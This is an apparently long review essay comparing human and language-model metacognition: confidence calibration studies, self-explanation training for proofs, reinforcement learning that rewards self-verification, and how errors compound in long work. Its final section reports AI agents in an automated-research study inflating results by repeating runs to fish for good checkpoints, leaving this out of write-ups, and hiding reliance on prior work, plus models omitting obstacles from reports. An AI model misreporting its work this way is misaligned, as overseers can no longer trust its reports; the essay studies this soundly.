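*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) lists several similarities between people and models. They give similar numbers when asked what words such as "likely" mean. The psychologist Asher Koriat has proposed that people feel confident when the same answer keeps coming to mind, and researchers can similarly estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and seeing how often its answers agree. The paper also cites five studies by Trent Cash and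 others that directly compare people and models on the same tasks.

### Estimates before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave five tasks to chatbots and to non-expert American adults recruited online. In the first two, 502 people predicted the results of football games and 106 predicted Oscar winners. In the third, 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. The last two tasks had 110 people each and two choices per question. One had 22 trivia questions, and the other had 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's. Each chatbot did the football task once a week for nine or ten weeks, and the other tasks 15 to 100 times.

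In the last three tasks, people and models did a practice round with feedback and estimated how many answers they would get right in the main round. They then did the main round without feedback and estimated their score again. The table shows the averages.

| Task | Who answered | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
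| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
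| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

ChatGPT-4 and the people recognised about the same number of sketches and started with similar estimates. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimate slightly, while ChatGPT-4 raised its to 16. Gemini recognised about one sketch in 20 and then estimated that it had recognised 14.

The results on whether people and models can adjust their expectations are mixed, although *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the research, states that only the humans seemed able to. On the trivia questions, people's first estimate was nearly right on average, but their second was lower than the 11 correct answers they could expect to get by guessing. Claude Haiku's estimates improved on both of its tasks, Claude Sonnet's improved on one, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's never improved.

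Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use their experience of doing a task, such as how hard it was to think of an answer, and that models have no such feelings. This could explain why ChatGPT and Gemini didn't improve, but Haiku's results don't fit this explanation well.

Average estimates can also hide individual errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Before the trivia questions, a typical person's estimate was wrong by 3.5 questions, even though the average estimate was nearly right. Across all five tasks, Cash and colleagues found that models' individual errors were smaller than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, larger in seven and about the same in four.

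### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People and models also rated their confidence in each answer. The table shows how well those ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, using the average AUROC for individual people and for individual runs of each model (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | Not tested | Not tested |
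| Oscars | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sketches | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trivia | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| University | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Models did better than people in four of these comparisons, worse in four and about the same in six. Cash and colleagues also calculated AUROC after pooling everyone's answers, and by that measure models did better in six comparisons and worse in none. But pooling puts people at a disadvantage because the way they use the rating scale tends to vary more from person to person than a model's does from run to run. A bold person may rate a wrong answer at 90% while a cautious person rates a right one at 60%, even if both are good at ranking their own answers.

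Steyvers and Peters point out that the comparison didn't control for accuracy, which affects AUROC. People answered only 52% of the trivia questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so they had little knowledge on which to base their confidence. Claude Sonnet answered 73% correctly.

The sketches allow a fairer comparison, because people and ChatGPT had nearly equal accuracy and the same sketches tended to be difficult for both. People's average AUROC on the sketches was 0.83 and ChatGPT's was 0.77, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when the researchers pooled the answers.

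Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent*, compared five models with only two people, both of whom had recently passed a professional coaching exam. The people and models answered 20 questions from a mock version of the exam, choosing the best and worst response to each situation. All of them got the best responses right, so there were no errors to detect there. On the worst responses, the models were right 40% of the time and the people 30%, and neither group's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

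The study also reports that the two people were overconfident by 74 percentage points on the worst responses. That figure can't be correct if they were right 30% of the time, because their average confidence would then have been 104%. GPT-4 helped write the questions and was also one of the five models tested.

Newer models may do better at some kinds of self-assessment. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Cash and Oppenheimer on how well models can report the weight they gave to different factors in a decision. GPT-5 did about as well as people, but the older GPT-4o did not.

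None of these studies had people and models look for a faulty step in a chain of reasoning. Confidence ratings can show which answers a person or model doubts, but not whether they can find the mistake.

### Why fair comparisons are difficult

The same questions may not be equally hard for people and models. In the trivia study, the questions people got right had almost no relation to the ones the models got right. Researchers could match the two groups' accuracy by giving them different questions, but then the groups would no longer be taking the same test. The measure meta-d′ avoids some of this problem by adjusting for accuracy.

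The way researchers ask for confidence ratings also affects the results. *Rescaling confidence* (Dai, 2026) found that over 75% of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three numbers. This gives many answers the same rating, which can hide differences between them. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results. A model that does poorly on one scale may therefore have more information about its errors than its ratings show.

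Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, which usually track accuracy better than its stated confidence. Steyvers and Peters compare this to studying rats, which wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a choice. But Steyvers and Peters consider stated confidence the real test of a model's metacognition, because an observer can work out the model's uncertainty from token probabilities without the model reporting it.

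Models have also learned from text in which people describe their confidence. A model might give a low rating because people usually express doubt about that kind of question, without assessing its own answer. In the trivia study, Claude Sonnet tended to be confident on the same questions as people (a correlation of 0.46), even though it didn't tend to get the same questions right. This is only weak evidence that the model was imitating people, because the study had just 22 questions and both may have responded to the same clues in the wording.

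Running one model 100 times provides less independent evidence than testing 100 people, because the runs tend to repeat the same answers.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

Cacioli's test battery, published in April 2026, applies methods from research on people to 20 models. No people have taken it yet, so it can't show whether models do better or worse than people. It contains 524 questions in six tasks, such as deciding whether 0.000999 is larger than 0.00100.

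The battery is based on Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control. Its main procedure comes from a 1996 study by Koriat and Goldsmith, in which people answered questions and then decided which answers to give and which to withhold. In five of the battery's tasks, the model decides whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet that the answer is right.

Cacioli found three main patterns:

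- Five models, including four versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong.
- DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it answered every question correctly in four of the tasks.
- Eight models were selective. On average, their withdrawal rates were 21 to 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with the largest difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

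The other six models didn't fit any of these patterns on average.

Cacioli interprets the first pattern as consistent with monitoring without control. But a model that keeps every answer may have no information about its errors, or may have it and not use it. Keep-or-withdraw decisions can't distinguish these two cases, so researchers would need another measure, such as a probe of the model's internal activity.

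The groupings are also uncertain. Each model answered each question only once, and moving the cut-offs by 5 percentage points would put nine or ten of the 20 models in a different group. Some results depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a difference of 93 points on one task, but only two of its 88 answers were wrong. Without that task, its average difference falls from 39 points to about 26.

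Accuracy and selective withdrawal were nearly unrelated across models, with a slightly positive correlation of 0.16. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, with the most accurate models tending to be the least selective, but the correlation doesn't support that description.

In the sixth task, which tests control before an answer, the model can answer directly for full credit if it is right, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes from this that it monitors its answers but doesn't regulate its choices. However, a hint is worth taking only if the model is less than 50% likely to be right without one, and Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering directly was usually the right choice.

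### Do models have metacognition at all?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, say that language models "lack metacognition entirely". People can notice uncertainty, detect errors and decline to judge. A model, they argue, only calculates which words are likely to come next, and has nothing that monitors conflict or the chance of error. On their account, a model that writes "I'm not sure" is producing a likely phrase rather than reporting an internal state, and it can't suspend judgement because it has to produce some output.

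The last point is weak because a model can output "I don't know", and the selective models in Cacioli's battery withdrew many of their wrong answers. A better argument for their view is that a model could do this without examining its own thinking. If it had learned that people often get obscure dates wrong, it could express doubt about every obscure date and be fairly well calibrated. This would fit Moran and Whiting's finding that the average judgment of many models usually predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgment did.

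Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that nothing inside a model distinguishes true continuations from false ones. This claim would be wrong if a model had an internal signal that separated its right answers from its wrong ones on equally difficult questions, and if changing that signal changed what the model did next. The Gemma experiments partly meet these conditions, because altering the model's internal activity changed how it judged its own answers.

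Others think a signal that tracks errors and guides revision is enough. Liu and colleagues write that metacognition can operate functionally in a language model and may not require consciousness or introspection. The best argument for this view is that it holds models to the same standard as people and animals. Researchers take a rat's willingness to wait as a sign of confidence without knowing what the rat experiences. Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after errors they didn't know they had made, so some human monitoring also happens without conscious report.

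This view would be hard to defend if the signal reflected only how hard a question is for models in general, or if removing it made no difference to which answers a model revised. Steyvers and Peters cite research in which models were worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's when interpreting uncertain statements. This weakens any claim that models monitor their own thinking specifically.

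If metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, "entirely" is too strong, because Gemma and the selective models in Cacioli's battery rejected their wrong answers more often than their right ones. But Liu and colleagues, who take a broad view of metacognition, conclude that models cannot yet do it robustly. Part of the dispute is about what the word means. Liu and colleagues note that many papers use "metacognition" for any procedure in which a model reflects on its answer and revises it, and a model can do that without detecting an error.

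## Can self-checking be taught to people and trained into models?

Training can improve self-checking in people and models, but most of the gains are modest, and some apply only to material similar to the training material. Lessons make people somewhat better at judging their own work, and a 20-minute lesson can teach students to read proofs more carefully. Developers can also train models to judge their own answers better. Rewarding a model only for right answers encourages it to write out checks, but many of those checks change nothing.

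### Teaching people to judge their own work

*Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving* (Janssen and Lazonder, 2024) combined 35 studies with 3,219 participants. People solved problems in subjects such as maths and science, then judged how well they had done or predicted how well they would do on similar problems. Each study compared people who did and didn't receive some kind of help. The researchers measured the gap between people's judgments and their actual performance, so someone who expected 8 right answers and got 5 was as inaccurate as someone who expected 2 and got 5.

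Overall, people who received help judged their work more accurately than those who didn't, by 0.25 standard deviations (g = 0.25), a small effect. If the scores follow bell curves, the average person who received help was more accurate than about 60% of those who didn't. The effect varied with the kind of help.

| Kind of help | Studies | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to think about how to choose and apply strategies | 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
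| Work on the whole task, such as extra practice problems | 9 | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.58 |
| An outside standard, such as the correct answer | 11 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.54 |
| Teaching or explaining the solution steps | 3 | 0.27 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| Training in how to monitor one's work | 4 | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| A mixture | 3 | 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.24 |
| Changing when or how often people judged themselves | 2 | −0.40 | −0.52 to −0.29 |

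Only the last kind did harm. In one of the two studies of this kind, primary school children judged their maths after a delay instead of immediately. In the other, adults rated their confidence more often while solving Latin squares, puzzles in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Janssen and Lazonder suggest that the delay made it harder for the children to use their experience of solving the problems, and that the extra ratings drew the adults' attention to what they already believed about their abilities.

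A delay before self-checking greatly helps people who are memorising lists (g = 0.93), probably because they then have to test whether they can still recall each item. People who have solved a problem can instead use evidence such as where they got stuck, which they may forget during a delay.

Apart from the harmful kind, the individual kinds of help didn't differ significantly from one another, so their order in the table may be due to chance. But an outside standard could plausibly help, because novices often have a poor idea of what a right answer looks like. Kruger and Dunning's students, for example, recognised most of their errors only after a lesson in the correct method. Janssen and Lazonder think the monitoring training may have failed because it taught people to review their steps without giving them anything to compare them with. That could also be why Allwood and Montgomery's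 participants got little from instructions to check, which they mostly followed as a matter of routine.

These results concern calibration and don't show that people caught more errors. The help worked better in laboratories (0.65, from six studies) than in classrooms and other less controlled settings (0.16, from 26 studies). It improved people's judgments of finished work (0.30) more than their predictions (0.15).

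### Explaining each line to oneself

Another approach is to have people explain material to themselves as they read it. The idea comes from *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), a study in which eight students learned Newtonian mechanics from a textbook over several weeks. The students had to answer questions on the background chapters correctly, with help if necessary, before starting the main chapter. They then talked aloud while studying three worked examples and solving 19 problems.

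Worked examples often leave out the reasons for their steps. In one, a block hangs from strings, and the solution starts with the forces on the knot where the strings meet. It doesn't explain why to choose the knot instead of the block, or how to tell that the three forces shown are the only ones acting on the knot. A student who works out these reasons can use them when the strings are arranged differently, while one who only copies the steps may not know where to begin.

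Chi and colleagues found that the more successful students, who solved 82% of the problems on average, explained more to themselves than the less successful ones, who solved 46%. The successful students were also better at noticing what they had and hadn't understood. But the study had eight students and didn't train them to explain, so it couldn't show that explaining caused the success. Students who understood more might simply have had more to explain.

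In a 1994 study by Chi and others, eighth-grade students who learned to explain a text on the circulatory system to themselves learned more from it than students who read it twice. Later experiments found similar benefits in other subjects, including mathematics.

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis applied the method to mathematical proofs in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014). Inglis and Alcock had already found that mathematicians look back and forth between the lines of a proof more than students do, apparently to find the reasons connecting the lines. If students miss errors because they read carelessly rather than because they can't follow the logic, a short lesson in how to read proofs might help.

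In a lesson of about 20 minutes, students were told to identify the main idea in each line, then explain the line using earlier parts of the proof or things they already knew. They saw an example and practised on another proof without feedback.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates to take this lesson or to read about the history of right-angled triangles. All the students then read a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. They commented on each line and took a test with the proof still in front of them. Those who had taken the lesson scored 18.2 out of 28 on average, compared with 14.2 for the others, a difference of almost one standard deviation.

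The trained students gave about twice as many explanations (11.5 compared with 5.8), including more that supplied a definition or theorem the proof hadn't stated. They also made fewer comments about whether they understood a line. The lesson may therefore have helped by giving them something to do when a line was unclear.

These students knew they were supposed to explain each line, so the extra explanations partly show that they followed instructions. In the second experiment, 28 students read silently while a camera tracked their eyes. Trained students again scored higher on the test, with 7.6 out of 10 compared with 5.6. Their eyes rested longer at each point and moved between lines more often, as the mathematicians' had.

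The third experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures. First-year students spent 15 minutes on a booklet about either self-explanation or time management, then read a proof and answered questions about it. Twenty days later, they read a different proof and answered questions about that one. Among the 107 students who attended both lectures, those who had studied self-explanation scored 0.41 standard deviations higher the first time and 0.35 higher the second. The effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment, but it was still present after 20 days.

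All of these tests measured how well students understood a proof, not whether they could find an error in one. Hodds and colleagues think careless reading explains why students miss errors, and their results fit that view. A direct test would give trained students the six proofs from Inglis and Alcock's experiment, in which untrained students rejected the flawed ones only about half the time. Even then, the students would be checking someone else's work. Explaining one's own solution might be less effective than explaining another person's, because a person can explain a wrong step using the same false belief that produced it.

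Having someone else supply the explanations seems to work less well. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) compared 28 students who studied an ordinary written proof with 21 who studied an "e-Proof", which added spoken commentary and marked the relevant lines with boxes and arrows. Students in an earlier course had liked e-Proofs. The two groups scored about the same immediately afterwards, but over the next two weeks the e-Proof group's average fell by 2.8 points out of 18, compared with 1.3 for the others. In a second study, eye tracking suggested that students with an e-Proof put less effort into reading when the commentary wasn't playing.

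### How rewarding right answers encourages rechecking

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, and the program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. In the version used by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, each attempt gets a score based on how it compares with the other attempts at the same problem:

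score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The score applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt.

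Suppose the model went back to fix an earlier step in two of the eight attempts, and one of those two was right. Only one of the other six was right. The scores add up to +1.15 for the two attempts with backtracking and −1.15 for the other six. Training will therefore tend to make backtracking more common, even though nobody told the model to backtrack and the program checked only the final answers.

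In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrote longer answers and re-examined its earlier steps more often as training went on. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a set format, without first showing it examples of careful reasoning. In one well-known example, the model stopped partway through a problem, wrote "Wait", and started to reconsider.

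The reward can strengthen a habit only if the habit sometimes appears in the model's attempts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by training two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more than Llama. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack, while Llama seldom did either.

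The researchers then trained Llama on examples that showed these habits and two others (setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target). Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. The examples worked even when their final answers were wrong, which suggests that Llama had lacked the habits rather than the correct solutions. But both models were small and the only task was a number game where checking is easy, so other models may need different habits for other tasks.

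### Does written reflection change the answer?

Rewarding a model only for its final answer doesn't distinguish useful checks from useless ones. An attempt that reaches the right answer and stops receives the same reward as one that then rechecks the answer three times, so a model may learn to write checks that do nothing.

*First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer each of eight reasoning models reached with its final answer after further reflection. The reflection mostly confirmed the first answer and did little to improve accuracy. The models also reflected more on easier maths problems than on harder ones, where there were more errors to find. On harder problems, they reasoned for longer before reaching a first answer.

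However, rarely changing an answer isn't in itself a sign of poor checking, because even a perfect checker would leave most answers alone if most were right. The comparison also starts only once the model has reached an answer, so if it fixes a mistake in the third line before then, the correction counts toward the accuracy of its first try.

Chen and colleagues cite other studies that reached a similar conclusion and call much of this reflection "fake verification" because it looks like checking but has little effect on the answer. They think it happens because models can't reliably tell whether their answers are right. But reflection can help, since the reasoning models in Tsui's experiments had almost no blind spot for errors in their own turn.

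### Training a model to judge its own answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether it would help to reward checking directly. They trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models, rewarding one copy for solving maths problems and the other only for judging whether its own answers to those problems were right. They gave the second copy equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge, so it couldn't do well by approving everything. They also left out problems on which every attempt had failed.

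The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests, the average length of an answer, and how accurately each copy judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Trained to | Maths accuracy | Tokens per answer | Accuracy judging another model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | Judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
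| 3B | Judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | Judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Copies trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as copies trained to solve them, and wrote much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the answers were shorter because these models check their work only when something seems wrong. Alternatively, judging an answer usually takes less writing than solving a problem, and the models may have carried this brevity over to solving problems.

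Practice at judging answers may make a model better at solving problems because the two tasks overlap. To decide whether 42 is the right answer to a maths problem, a model often has to work through the problem. The benefit might be smaller for tasks where checking an answer teaches little about how to find one.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model correspondingly better at checking its answers. The last column supports this for the two smaller models. Before this training, they judged 45.6% and 59.8% of the other model's solutions correctly. Training them to solve problems barely changed the first model's accuracy and lowered the second's. But it raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training it to judge did. Even larger models might benefit more from learning to solve problems, but the study didn't test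 any.

In a test with planted errors, GPT-4.1 rewrote the opening steps of Qwen2.5 7B's solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, and the models continued from there. The model trained to judge its answers reached the right answer significantly more often than the original model or the one trained to solve problems. Training to solve problems helped only slightly.

This is good evidence that the training taught the model to recover from a bad start, a more useful skill than writing "let me check" more often. It is weaker evidence that the model can find its own mistakes, because GPT-4.1 made the mistakes in the test. Panko's students and the models in Tsui's study had particular trouble with errors they had already let pass. The test also had no error-free openings, so it couldn't show whether the model had become more likely to abandon sound reasoning.

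In a further experiment, training the smallest model to judge solutions made its verdicts slightly useful for choosing answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose an answer by combining a majority vote with its own verdicts on the solutions. After training, adding the verdicts to the vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on one test and 1.4 on another. It made no difference on a third, and on a fourth it raised the score from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more right answer out of 30. Before training, adding the verdicts gave almost no gain on any test and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on one.

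Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. It raised the three models' average maths accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which was 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than when they were trained only to solve problems. Training on both tasks within the same step worked less well, and the largest model did worse than when it was trained only to solve problems.

### Rewarding honest assessments of proofs

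A program can check a final number but usually can't check a proof written in ordinary language. DeepSeek addressed this with DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. The company first trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs and grade them. It then trained the model to write a proof and assess it, rewarding it for the quality of the proof and for how well its assessment matched the verifier's.

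Under this system, a model that makes a mistake gets a higher reward for admitting it than for declaring the proof complete. The reward is highest if the model fixes the mistake before it finishes, so the system also encourages revision. This encourages honest self-checking more directly than rewarding final answers does, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

The verifier can also make mistakes. It might give a bad proof the right grade but describe a flaw that isn't there, so DeepSeek added another check on whether the reported flaws were real. Even so, if the verifier and the model both overlook an error, the model earns a reward for calling the proof sound. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very difficult undergraduate mathematics exam, using a great deal of computing for each problem. That score reflects the whole system,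 including repeated attempts and checks, so it doesn't show how much the reward for honest assessment contributed.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) looked more closely at what a model learns from this kind of training. They had ten small open models answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without any written reasoning. For each question, the researchers calculated two numbers from the probabilities each model gave the options.

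The model's accuracy was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency was how strongly it favoured any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If a model gives each of four options 25%, its consistency is 0. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is about 0.88. When that favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question is 0.01, even though it gives the same answer nearly every time.

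The researchers trained each model, with an added probe, to predict its accuracy before answering, then tested it on topics left out of that training. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence stated in words by models without this training. Some of the improvement could come from using a probe instead of words. There was no exact comparison because an untrained probe produces meaningless numbers.

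The researchers trained the models to predict accuracy, but the models often predicted consistency instead. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When the model strongly favoured a wrong answer, it usually predicted that it would be right. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level, even on questions where it almost always chose the same wrong answer.

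On arithmetic the pattern was reversed, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test covered new topics such as ophthalmology. When every model was tested on all the sets of questions, the predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more the predictions tracked consistency.

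Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge and tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge. A model that tracks consistency uses information about its own current state, which is available for any question. A model that tracks accuracy has learned where it tends to go wrong, which an outside observer could also learn by watching its results. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

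Consistency is much like the first-order confidence described earlier, so it can't expose errors a model makes confidently. Training therefore greatly improved the models' predictions but didn't teach them to recognise such errors on unfamiliar topics.

The models had to predict their accuracy before answering, so they couldn't use the answer as evidence. Training a model to judge finished answers, as Chen and colleagues did, might give it a more general way to catch confident errors. The training in Yax and colleagues' study also left the adapted models unable to answer questions. Each could predict how well its original version would do, but that is different from a single model that can both answer and recognize when its answer may be wrong.

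### What carries over to new tasks?

The lesson on reading proofs helped students with a new proof almost three weeks later, even though it taught a general method and gave no hints about that proof. The experiment didn't test whether the students had also become better at checking a computer program or an essay. In Janssen and Lazonder's analysis, help had roughly similar effects in maths, science and reasoning. This shows that people can learn to judge their work in different subjects, but it doesn't show that learning to do so in one subject helps in another.

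Chen and colleagues trained models by having them judge their own answers, and the skill carried over to judging another model's answers. All the problems were mathematical, so the study did not test whether the skill carries over to other subjects. Yax and colleagues did test new subjects, and found that models could still judge how settled their answers were, but what they had learned about where they usually went wrong did not carry over.

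People may rely on a similar general signal. In a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, cited by Yax and colleagues, people's confidence about what they had seen matched how consistently they gave the same answer more closely than whether it was right. This fits Koriat's account of why people feel confident. If people do rely on such a signal, advice to trust their doubts could help them in many subjects, but it wouldn't help with a false belief they hold firmly.

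Self-explanation could sometimes get around this problem, because it makes a person look for the reason behind a step instead of asking how sure they feel. Someone who confidently assumes that every number with a certain property has a prime factor with the same property may discover, when they try to explain why, that they have no reason to believe it. The person still needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad reason, and Hodds and colleagues note earlier work showing that self-explanations are often wrong.

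## How far can self-checking be trusted in long work, and what do outside checks add?

Self-checking becomes less reliable as work gets longer, because each step is another chance to miss an error. Outside checks catch many errors that the author missed, but most test whether the steps are right, not whether the author solved the right problem.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a person or model gets each step right 98% of the time, and an error in one step makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. Then:

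chance that every step is right = (accuracy per step)^(number of steps)

If each step independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko applies the same reasoning to spreadsheets. He reports that people get 95% to 98% of formulas right as they write them. The table shows the chance that a spreadsheet contains at least one wrong formula, not counting copies of the same formula.

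| Formulas | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.3% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 63.6% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 86.7% | 39.4% |
| 500 | about 100% | about 100% | 91.8% |

Panko says that when told 5% of formulas are wrong, many people guess that a whole spreadsheet has a 15% or 20% chance of containing an error. That would be about right for a spreadsheet with three or four formulas.

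Real errors often come in clusters, which can change the result a great deal. Someone who misreads 2% of problems, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no other mistakes is still 98% accurate per step, but completes 98% of 50-step problems without an error, rather than the 36% given by the formula. The formula is therefore a better guide to slips, which happen more or less at random, than to misunderstandings. It also doesn't account for errors that make no difference to the final answer.

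### Catching errors along the way

Checking each step before starting the next lowers the error rate per step. The table starts from 98% accuracy and assumes that checking never makes a correct step wrong.

| Share of errors repaired | Errors left per step | Chance that 50 steps are all right | Chance that 200 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 36% | 2% |
| 50% | 1% | 61% | 13% |
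| 80% | 0.4% | 82% | 45% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95% | 82% |

A check that repairs half the errors is a real help over 50 steps but not nearly enough for 200.

False alarms can cancel out this benefit. If the check repairs half the errors but also spoils one right step in 100, the error rate per step falls only from 2% to 1.98%. The chance of getting all 50 steps right is then 37%, almost the same as with no check.

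Early checks also save work. Suppose a perfect checker looks only at the final result, and the author has to start again if any step is wrong. If each attempt has a 36% chance of success, the author will need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 137 steps. If the checker looked at each step as the author finished it, the author would need only about 51 steps. These figures assume that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic for an author who tends to repeat mistakes.

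### Failing to notice and failing to report

People who ask for a long piece of work often read only the author's summary of it. A summary can leave out a problem because the author never noticed it, or because the author noticed and didn't say so. Better self-checking would help only in the first case, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell which case applies.

Language models now often work as agents, carrying out tasks on their own by opening files and running programs. This work leaves a transcript that researchers can compare with the model's final report.

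*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics chips to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the models' methods with a recent one that people had devised and neither model had seen. Allowing for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's method did not improve performance.

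Both models reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, for example, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless.

In the transcripts, both models recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model in training. Its write-up mentioned the runs only in passing, and only for some measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both models had therefore noticed the problem but failed to report it fully. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

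In their write-ups, the models also overstated how new their methods were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably learned about the human method in training. It got the best score by partly rebuilding that method, and it searched the code it had been given for the method's name. Its write-up mentioned neither the method nor any other earlier work, which also looks like a failure to report. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main new idea, although the change contributed little to its score. It may have misjudged the change, so it isn't clear which kind of failure this was.

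OpenAI found a related problem in two models it released in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In most other tests of their behaviour, they scored about the same as the older model.

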